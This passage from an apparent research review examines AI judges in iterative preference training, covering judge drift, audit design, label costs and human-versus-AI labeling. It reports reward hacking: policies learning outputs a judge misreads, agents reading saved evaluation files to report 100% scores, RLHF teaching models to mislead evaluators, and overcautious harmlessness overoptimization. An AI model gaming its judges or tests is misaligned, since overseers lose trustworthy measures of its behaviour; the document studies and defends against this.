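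Zhou also had the original judge, with its weights frozen, score a sample of the answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so most of the change came from the answers, not the judge. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

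Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step and got about 84% of problems right, the gap after training was 9 points, compared with 74 without reasoning. Drift can therefore be largest on tasks where the policy is often wrong, and on open-ended tasks developers usually don't know how often the policy is wrong.

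A drop of 10 or 15 points in judge accuracy can mean that training makes a policy worse instead of better. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved a policy, while judges at 81% or below left it worse than it started. These cutoffs come from one experiment and probably vary by task.

### PROBE: a judge that flagged almost everything

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with people's and then looking back through training. They trained a small language model to play a customer and get a flight-booking assistant to break its operating rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. For the other four, the judge, also a language model, helped decide whether the assistant had broken the rule, and its verdicts counted toward the customer model's reward.

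The researchers had checked beforehand that the judge gave the same label on more than 90% of repeated calls. They later labeled 208 instances themselves, with two people labeling each, and disagreed on only one. The table compares the judge's labels with the human labels on the other 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

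The judge flagged 159 of the 207 instances (77%) as violations, while people flagged 42 (20%). Although the judge was consistent, it agreed with people on only 82 instances (39.6%). At these flagging rates, chance agreement is $0.77 \times 0.20 + 0.23 \times 0.80 \approx 34\%$, which gives a kappa of 0.084.

Because the judge's verdicts fed into the reward, Mishra and colleagues also tracked them across training checkpoints. One rule required the assistant to get the user's confirmation before changing a booking. In the GRPO run, the judge's count of violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the assistant's bookings confirmed none of them. The customer model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. DPO runs showed no such rise, possibly because DPO ignores the size of the scores.

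People labeled one pooled sample, so the human labels measure the judge's overall error but not how it changed during training. The evidence for change over time comes from the program, which could miss violations that need interpretation. The annotators were also the paper's authors. The judge's errors had little effect on the study's conclusions. When the researchers rescored everything with programs, the best customer models exposed 55% of the rules rather than 60%, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

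### High correlation, poor choices

A judge can also look accurate because the test includes easy distinctions that the loop never uses. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses. But it recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain, and it picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

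Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had weak responses throughout, and both the judge's scores and the reference labels were low for them. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference labels. These differences are no use to best-of-n, DPO and GRPO, which all compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

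A small pilot gave a starker result. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The setup resembles a refresh round because one model wrote all the responses. However, 24 prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and the reference scores came from another language model, not people.

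Landesberg also found that asking the judge which of two responses was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, mainly by removing ties. But in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately (for GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12.3% against 26.2%).

The choice of pairs affects the result at least as much. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2% with the same judge. Something like the reverse may happen over a refresh loop. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiment, the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine. An unchanged judge would get more of these closer pairs wrong, so its agreement with people would fall even without any exploitation. Landesberg studies only a single selection step with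 a fixed judge and states that repeated optimization is out of scope.

### Human labels on every round are missing

No paper since mid-2025 appears to have tracked an AI judge's accuracy by collecting human labels on each round's samples, although older examples may exist. Yuan and colleagues used human comparisons to evaluate the policy, not the judge, and DeepSeekMath-V2's developers gave no figures for their spot checks.

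Some systems track errors during training without people. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected, since the checker sometimes rejects correct ones. The method uses the disagreements to keep a running estimate of the checker's error rate as the policy changes, and corrects the policy's updates for that rate. The method did better than rechecking alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. The estimate covers only wrongly rejected answers, though, so it would miss judge hacking, which works by getting wrong answers accepted.

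### An audit that would detect drift

An audit that could separate the possible causes would add these steps to each round:

1. Draw prompts at random from the round and take one pair per prompt, chosen by the same rule that selects the training pairs.
2. Have people label the pairs without seeing the judge's verdict, and have a second person label at least some of them independently.
3. Mix in pairs from an anchor set, a fixed collection that people labeled before training began.
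4. Have the current judge, the previous round's judge and a judge from another model family label everything.

Using the same selection rule matters because a judge's accuracy depends on which pairs it is tested on. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the judge's accuracy differed between two tests.

Running the previous judge on the new responses splits a rise in the average score into two parts. Write $\bar J_s(\pi_t)$ for the average score that the judge from round $s$ gives to the responses from round $t$. Then

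$$\bar J_t(\pi_t) - \bar J_{t-1}(\pi_{t-1}) = \underbrace{\bar J_t(\pi_t) - \bar J_{t-1}(\pi_t)}_{\text{the judge changed}} + \underbrace{\bar J_{t-1}(\pi_t) - \bar J_{t-1}(\pi_{t-1})}_{\text{the responses changed}}$$

Suppose the average judge score rises from 3.8 in one round to 4.4 in the next, and the previous judge gives the new responses 4.1. The change in the judge accounts for 0.3 of the rise, and the change in the responses accounts for the other 0.3. If people rate the two rounds' responses at 3.5 and 3.6 on the same scale, only 0.1 of the rise is real improvement. The remaining 0.2 of the responses' share comes from responses that the previous judge overrates. Human labels are needed only to separate real improvement from overrating, not to separate the judge's change from the responses' change.

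The anchor set shows whether a co-evolving judge has become worse at a fixed task. Developers should not tune the judge on it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories reached 80% agreement with human labels on them but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The policy must not be able to read the anchor answers either. In early runs from the same work, agents with file access found saved evaluation outputs, and runs that exploited them reported scores of 100%.

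Having people relabel some anchor pairs each round also shows whether their standards have changed. Answer keys also need checking. Wang inspected 300 answers that the judge had accepted but that were marked wrong under the answer key, and found that the program reading the answers had misread 5.7% of them.

Agreement between two people is usually treated as the upper limit for a judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 items (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% (kappa 0.71), so it had little room to improve. But a judge can come close to this limit and still get clear cases wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), kappa on one four-way label was 0.52 between judge and person and 0.54 between two people, yet when both people chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories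 into two raised this match rate to 85.2%.

Human–human agreement is also not a strict ceiling on the judge's agreement with people. If two people agree on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent, each is right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them on about 89% of pairs, which is above the 80% ceiling. Human–human agreement is more useful as a measure of how hard each round's pairs are, and the table shows how it helps explain a fall in the judge's agreement.

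| Judge and people, anchor pairs | Judge and people, fresh pairs | Two people, fresh pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | Steady | The policy has moved toward responses that the judge misreads |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The judge has become worse |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The pairs have become harder to tell apart |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No drift, or a mistake that people share with the judge |

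The last row carries a risk, since Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that RLHF can teach a model to mislead human evaluators. Labelers who can look up facts and run code are harder to mislead than those who only read the response.

A second judge is much cheaper than human labelers, but its value depends on which model is used. Zhou had other models score the trained policy's wrong answers. The policy's own judge went from accepting 65% of them to 91%, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57%, a widening gap that would have been a clear warning. Gemma-3-12B, from a third family, went from 76% to 92%, so a developer who had chosen it would have seen the two judges increasingly agree. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a jury of judges keeps a doubt that its members share and passes it on to the trained model. Disagreement with a second judge is a good reason to get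 human labels, but agreement is weak evidence that the first judge is right.

The second judge can be more independent if it solves the problem before it uses the candidate answer. In Zhou's experiment, a judge prompted to recompute the solution while checking the answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. This method works only where two answers can match exactly, so it doesn't extend to essays or advice.

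Developers also have to decide how often to run the audit. In Wang's runs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after an average of 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing, so an audit every few hundred steps would have come too late. Kleinkop and colleagues tested triggers based on recent errors. They let judges adjust their prompts from human scores on customer-service conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of scores. Compared with an unadjusted prompt, one method's error was 54% lower before the change, 8% higher just after it, and 32% lower at the end. For both methods they tried, adjusting the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 conversations passed a threshold gave a lower overall error than adjusting it on a fixed schedule. The experiment assumed perfect, immediate human scores, which no training loop has.

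### How many labels each round needs

Small validation sets can reject a bad judge but can't detect gradual drift. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sets a sensible entry test. A judge must reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both a development set and a held-out set, and people may reject at most 15% of the lies it reports. But each set has only 30 items. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, its measured agreement on a set that size has a standard error of about 7 points.

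The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of pairs needed in each round. With a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the change, a fall in agreement from $p_1 = 0.80$ to $p_2 = 0.75$ requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

or about 1,100 pairs per round. The number changes quickly with the size of the fall.

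| Agreement falls from 80% to | Pairs needed per round |
|---|---|
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |

Detecting the fall in the worked example, from 87.5% to 67.5%, would take only about 65 answers per round, so even a small set of labels can reveal severe hacking. If the first-round sample is large enough to make the starting rate practically certain, each later round needs only about 530 pairs to detect a fall to 75%.

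Comparing each of eight later rounds with the first at the 5% level gives up to a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the eight tests keeps that chance at or below 5%, but raises the required sample further, to about 1,800 pairs per round. The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but several pairs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts.

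Noise in the human labels makes the measured drop in a judge's accuracy smaller than the true drop. If each labeler is right 89% of the time, as in the calculation above, a drop in the judge's true accuracy from 80% to 75% lowers its measured agreement with the labels by only 3.9 points. Detecting that takes about 2,100 pairs per round. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, one label on each pair would cost at least \$2,100 per round.

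## Direct comparisons with human labels

Human audits measure how far a judge has drifted, but not how the policy would have turned out if people had labeled its training data. Evidence on that comes from developers who refreshed their reward signals with human labels and from experiments that replaced human labelers with AI judges or the reverse.

### Refresh rounds with people

The first large example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. For about five weeks, the researchers updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and collected comparisons on the new policies. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 they already had on helpfulness. In each round, they pooled the new and old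 comparisons and trained a fresh policy. They also kept several versions in use at once to get varied pairs, because RLHF narrows the range of a policy's responses.

The gains might have come from having more data, so Bai and colleagues ran a test with equal amounts. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models and another on about the same number, split evenly between the earliest models, an intermediate method that picked the best of many samples, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports refreshing the data, although the second dataset was also more varied and the researchers suspect that crowdworker quality had improved by the later weeks.

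The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out pairs from the earliest models, 70% from the intermediate method and 67% from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart.

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. It trained five successive RLHF versions, collecting new labels before each.

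*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* compares its chat model with ChatGPT in three ways. Scored by the reward models used in its own training, the policy was ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. GPT-4 gave it a smaller lead, though the last version still won more than 60% of comparisons. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties, which is a 53% win rate without ties. The prompts differed between tests, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the lead was largest with the reward models, smaller with GPT-4, and smallest with people, as we would expect if the reward models overrated the policy most and an unrelated AI judge overrated it somewhat.

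Later work at Meta still used human labelers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes rounds in which the reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. The developers discarded pairs whose two responses were too similar.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) covers 15 versions of Meta's social chat models between January 2024 and September 2025, with trained annotators' preferences as the main reward signal. In seven-day tests on real users, seven of eight deployed versions increased engagement over the baseline, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%. User behavior is a check independent of both the annotators and the reward models. But engagement measures how much people chat, which may have little to do with whether the answers are accurate or good for them. The tests also compare whole models, so they don't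 isolate the effect of fresh labels.

### A simulated labeler that is always right

The simulation by Wolf and colleagues, described in the first section, removes those complications. It indicates how much correct labels can achieve, but not how well AI judges would do. The researchers labeled responses to 1,000 prompts in each of the four rounds and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

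After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. Policies from the fourth round still scored above zero at that divergence.

Keeping all the earlier labels worked best, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. A variant trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first round, so fresh responses helped even without more data. Averaging the reward models from several rounds, or combining their scores, did not beat keeping all the data.

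Old labels may be less of an advantage when people do the labeling. The gold labeler never changed its standards, so a label from the first round was as good as one from the fourth. Still, Meta's experience with Llama 2 also favors keeping old data. Up to the third RLHF version, the researchers fine-tuned only on samples from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

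Correct labels did not fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Restarting from the instruction-tuned model was more reliable. A developer who discovers drift late may therefore need to return to an older policy as well as correct the labels.

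As the first section noted, gains tapered off and a little overoptimization remained even with this labeler, so a small gap between the reward and independently measured quality does not prove that an AI judge has failed.

### Swapping the labeler on the same pairs

Later in 2022, Anthropic made the first large switch from human to AI labels. Its Constitutional AI method replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices and kept human labels for helpfulness. The resulting policy beat a supervised baseline, but Anthropic had also added a step in which the model revised its own responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) points out that Anthropic did not directly compare human and AI feedback.

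Lee and colleagues made that comparison on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used existing datasets of response pairs that people had already labeled, from OpenAI and Anthropic. The experiment had four steps:

1. PaLM 2 L, the large judge in Guo and colleagues' experiment, labeled the same pairs, reading each in both orders.
2. One reward model trained on the human labels and another on the AI labels.
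3. A small policy, PaLM 2 XS, trained against each reward model with reinforcement learning.
4. Human evaluators ranked the policies' responses, or for harmlessness marked each response as harmless or harmful.

The table gives the results in percent. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted correctly. Figures for the first two tasks are win rates over the starting model, and those for the third are shares of responses that evaluators marked harmless.

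| Task | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | Policy from human labels | Policy from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3 | 74.2 | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64 | 63 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | 76 | 88 |

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. The policy trained on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%.

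The harmlessness result may make the AI labels look better than they are, because a response that declines to engage counts as harmless and the evaluators on this task did not rate usefulness. Bai and colleagues had already seen policies overoptimize for harmlessness, for example by recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were trying to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse of two. Bai and colleagues found that such data taught the model what to avoid but little about how to respond well.

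The comparison of reward-model accuracy also favors the model trained on human labels, because the held-out human choices came from the same annotation efforts as its training labels. That model was more accurate, but it did not lead to better policies.

### How much the tie can show

An even result could mean that the AI and human labels were equally good, or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect a difference. Two other results from Lee and colleagues are relevant to which explanation is right.

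The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS. It agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Yet the policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the larger labeler. After adjustment for summary length, both policies had a 59% win rate. If a 15-point drop in label accuracy barely changes the win rate over the starting model, similar win rates for human and AI labels are weak evidence that the labels are equally good.

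Second, they compared two prompts for PaLM 2 L. Labels from the better prompt matched human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, against 76.1% for the other, and evaluators preferred the policy trained with the better prompt 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length). A direct comparison of policies can therefore detect a small difference in labels. Surprisingly, the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate on held-out human choices (74.2% against 77.9%), which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a judge's measured agreement did not predict how well the policies trained with it performed.

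Sample size also limits the conclusion. All the human evaluations covered about 2,000 instances, each with three raters. If one direct comparison used 500 of those instances, the win rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points, and a true advantage of three or four points for either side could go undetected.

Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement with human labels to an estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same summarization dataset. But they measured PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the annotators had been confident. Those pairs are easier, so its agreement on all pairs would probably have been lower.

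*Llama 2* includes a harder test, because its pairs came from successive versions of one policy. GPT-4, with a one-line prompt asking for the better of two answers, agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. Meta's own helpfulness reward model, trained on far more than a million comparisons, reached only 63.2% on helpfulness. The reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Even a specialized model could learn little from the labels on close pairs, so GPT-4's low score reflects the annotators' errors as well as its own. Current judges with better prompts may do considerably better than GPT-4, a 2023 model.

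### What labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of one summarization label at 2023 prices. GPT-4 charged \$0.03 per thousand tokens read and \$0.06 per thousand written. A labeling prompt had 830 tokens and the written reasoning 61, and the judge saw each pair in both orders:

$$2 \times \left(0.83 \times \$0.03 + 0.061 \times \$0.06\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The estimate for human labeling uses Google Cloud's rate of about \$0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words, or \$0.67 per label, about 11 times the cost of an AI label. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeler. In Lambert's more recent figures, the ratio is above 100.

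Meta's 1.42 million comparisons would have cost about \$950,000 at \$0.67 each, or about \$85,000 at \$0.06 each. Both figures are probably too low, because Meta's conversations were longer than a Reddit post with two summaries and its annotators had to write the prompts as well as compare the answers.

Speed matters more than money in some training loops. Assuming three minutes per comparison, Meta's last weekly batch needed about 310 people working 40 hours each. Weekly batches also limit the loop to weekly rounds. Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback collected new labels at every training step, which would be impractical with people.

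### When cheap labels beat unbiased ones

The price difference allows a simple calculation, which does not come from a published experiment. Suppose a developer spends \$1,000 per round, which buys about 1,490 human labels or 16,700 AI labels at Lee and colleagues' prices. The developer wants to learn how often people prefer responses with some feature, such as a closing summary. Suppose the true rate is one half, people's labels are random but unbiased, and the judge's rate is off by $b$. The formula from the theory section then gives the largest bias at which AI labels still estimate the rate at least as well:

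$$b^* = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_h} - \frac{1}{N_a}}$$

Here $N_h$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of human and AI labels on pairs that differ in the feature. Both grow as the developer pools labels across rounds.

| Rounds of pooled labels | Feature differs in 1% of pairs | Feature differs in 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

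The judge in the theory section, which overrated summaries by half a point, had a bias of about 12 percentage points. For a rare feature in a single round, it would do about as well as people on the same budget, but after four rounds people would do clearly better.

A one-round experiment such as Lee and colleagues' shows AI labels at their best. Cheaper AI judges make AI labels more competitive again in early rounds. The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that human labelers are unbiased.

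### Human labels are noisy and they drift

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found 63% agreement. By the previous section's calculation, each group would then be right about 75% of the time, though some of the disagreement may reflect taste rather than error. Meta's researchers, who used three raters per comparison, also found limited agreement. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

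Some human mistakes are systematic. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and most of the time the workers didn't, unlike the careful labeler in the first section's citation example. They often preferred responses with links that didn't work, so a reward model trained on their choices would have learned to favor such links.

Their reward model also penalized admissions of ignorance. In one test pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent but gives the wrong numbers of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the second. Fein and colleagues found a similar penalty for hedged answers in much newer reward models.

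Human standards change between rounds as well:

- Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues suggest that workers who had become used to better models may have judged older ones differently.
- Meta brought in new annotators as the Llama 2 batches grew, and asked them for progressively harder prompts.
- Nie and colleagues revised the annotators' questions in response to user feedback, new features and observed failures.

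The standards that human labelers apply can therefore change between rounds, as a co-evolving judge's do. Developers often make these changes deliberately, for example to have annotators penalize a newly noticed fault, but they make scores from different rounds hard to compare. The anchor pairs described in the previous section are as useful for detecting these changes as for auditing a judge.

Late rounds also contain more close comparisons. The share of Llama 2 comparisons that annotators marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches as the policy improved. The reward model then learns less from each label, so a human refresh yields less information per dollar just as the gains in Wolf and colleagues' simulation level off.

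### Dividing the work between people and judges

In Constitutional AI, people labeled helpfulness, where users' wishes define the goal, and a model applied written rules to label harm, where the developer sets the standard. This division makes sense if the rules are clearer than individual crowdworkers' instincts.

Another approach is to train the reward model on both human and AI preferences, as Lee and colleagues did for summarization. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Evaluators had no clear preference between the two policies. It is unclear from the paper whether the AI labeled newly sampled responses or the existing pairs. If it labeled the existing pairs, its labels covered no new responses, so the lack of improvement would be unsurprising.

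People can also give the judge guidelines and examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds reward models from preference data, language models labeled pairs using the human annotators' guideline and up to eight example pairs. But examples don't always help. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, adding eight examples to a detailed prompt lowered PaLM 2 L's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%.

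The Skywork human labels may also not be independent of the AI judges. The researchers deleted sentences about using language models from the human annotators' guideline before giving it to the judges, which suggests that annotators could consult such models. If they did, some of the judges' mistakes could reappear in the human labels.

A fourth option is to let the judge label every pair and route the doubtful ones to people. Lee and colleagues did not test routing, but their figures allow an estimate. PaLM 2 L favored the same position in both orders on 18% of summary pairs, which means that swapping the summaries reversed its choice. Sending those pairs to people would cost

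$$\$0.06 + 0.18 \times \$0.67 \approx \$0.18$$

per pair on average, about a quarter of the cost of full human labeling. With PaLM 2 XS, which was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, the average would be about \$0.44 at the same price per AI label, and most of the savings would disappear.

Like CREAM's consistency signal, this rule misses the pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong. Also auditing a random 5% of the remaining pairs would expose some of these errors and cost about three cents more per pair. In a batch the size of Meta's last one, this would yield about 10,000 audited pairs, far more than the 1,100 needed to detect a five-point fall in agreement. A round of 1,000 pairs would yield about 40, enough to reveal only severe failures.

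### Where each labeler has the advantage

One argument for human labelers is that their errors are usually independent of the policy's, because people misjudge an answer for different reasons than the policy had for writing it. Their mistakes can still match the policy's habits, as they did for broken links and in the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues. Independence also helps only if the labeler can see the mistake. A crowdworker with no time to check a long proof makes errors independent of the policy's but still can't correct the policy.

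People also have authority over what they want, so if users prefer blunt career advice, a judge that favors gentle advice is wrong by definition. But the labelers are rarely the users. At the start of Anthropic's project, about 20 prolific crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the company largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, so the labels reflected those workers' preferences more than the public's.

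A frozen judge is more consistent than a group of crowdworkers, and on technical tasks a strong judge may have more subject knowledge than an affordable annotator. Experts have that knowledge but label slowly, as DeepSeek's researchers found with proofs.

These considerations suggest using AI judges for high-volume labeling and for tasks where they can check the answer, and human labelers for questions of taste and for random audits. But the evidence for this division is mostly indirect, because no experiment has tested it over several rounds of retraining.

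### The comparison that is still missing

The main experiments differ in whether the responses were fresh, who labeled them, or both.

| Experiment | First condition | Second condition | Result according to human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Mix of older and newer responses, human labels | Older responses, human labels | First preferred |
| Lee and colleagues | Stored responses, AI labels | Stored responses, human labels | About even on two tasks, AI ahead on harmlessness |
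| Guo and colleagues | Fresh responses, AI labels from a large judge | Stored responses, human labels | First preferred |

In another experiment that adds to the last row, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 XS score the policy's current responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. The resulting policies beat the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policies trained on human labels. On the dialogue task, the judge was a frozen copy of the initial policy. Evaluators did not compare these policies directly with the ones trained on human labels.

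None of these experiments compares human and AI labels on fresh responses, and none compares them over several rounds of retraining. These comparisons would be the most relevant to a developer choosing between human and AI labels for the next refresh. Nobody appears to have published one, although AI companies may have run such tests internally.

At least for short texts, evaluating the policies would cost more than labeling the training pairs. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labeling four rounds of 1,000 pairs, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, would cost about \$2,700 with people and \$240 with a judge. To detect a 55% win rate against an even split, evaluators would need to compare the two policies on about 780 prompts after each round. With three human raters per prompt, that would cost roughly \$6,300 over the four rounds.

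The evaluators should be different people from the labelers, because a policy trained on one group's choices will tend to please that group. The evaluators would also need time and tools to check claims.

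## What published training recipes do

Published recipes rarely include a long refresh loop. Most open recipes use a single pass of preference training, mainly on responses from other models, labeled by a frozen judge. Reinforcement learning usually follows, during which a frozen judge may score the policy's current responses for hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Tülu 3, the reference recipe

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe a recipe that several later projects measure themselves against. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, released the models along with their data and code. The models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 and go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The preference pairs for the DPO stage came from three steps:

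1. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of open and proprietary models wrote a response.
2. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. The response with the highest average became the winner, and a random response with a lower average became the loser.

Few of these responses came from the policy. In one subset of 19,444 pairs, a response from the fine-tuned policy was paired with one from another model. These were about 7% of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% of the 334,302 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. The recipe has no second round in which GPT-4o labels responses from the DPO-trained model.

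Lambert and colleagues tested whether including the policy's own responses helped. Using the same prompts and labeler, they built one dataset entirely from other models' responses and others that included the policy's. Including the policy's responses raised the average benchmark score, although the paper plots the gain without stating its size. They also expanded UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, by recombining the four responses to each one, but average performance stayed about the same.

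### Whose responses to train on

The advantage of training on a policy's own responses depends on the policy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO on three models and tried every order of the policy's own responses and stored responses from other models. One small, fixed reward model, PairRM, labeled all the data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

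| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' responses, then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others' responses, then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Its own responses, then others' | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Its own responses, then its own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best when it learned from other models' responses first. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy needs varied responses early on and high-quality ones later, and they propose a test for when to switch. The three models differ in many other ways, so the experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the pattern itself. Phi-2's results probably mean little,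 because most of its differences are not much larger than the standard error, which is about 0.8 points for a win rate near 5% on 805 prompts. The gaps for Llama and Zephyr are far too large to be noise.

The clearest open example of a real refresh loop is an older paper, *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted to reproduce the iterative training that Anthropic and Meta had described but could not afford human labels, so they fitted a reward model to a mix of public preference datasets and kept it fixed as the labeler. Prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge would have been much worse, since that model picked the better response on 44% of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, compared with 65% for the reward model built on it.

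Each of the three rounds used 20,000 new prompts. The policy generated 16 responses to each, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked formed a preference pair. The policy was then trained with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with the KL penalty always measured from the original fine-tuned model.

| | Fine-tuned start | One-shot DPO | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
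| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K (%) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

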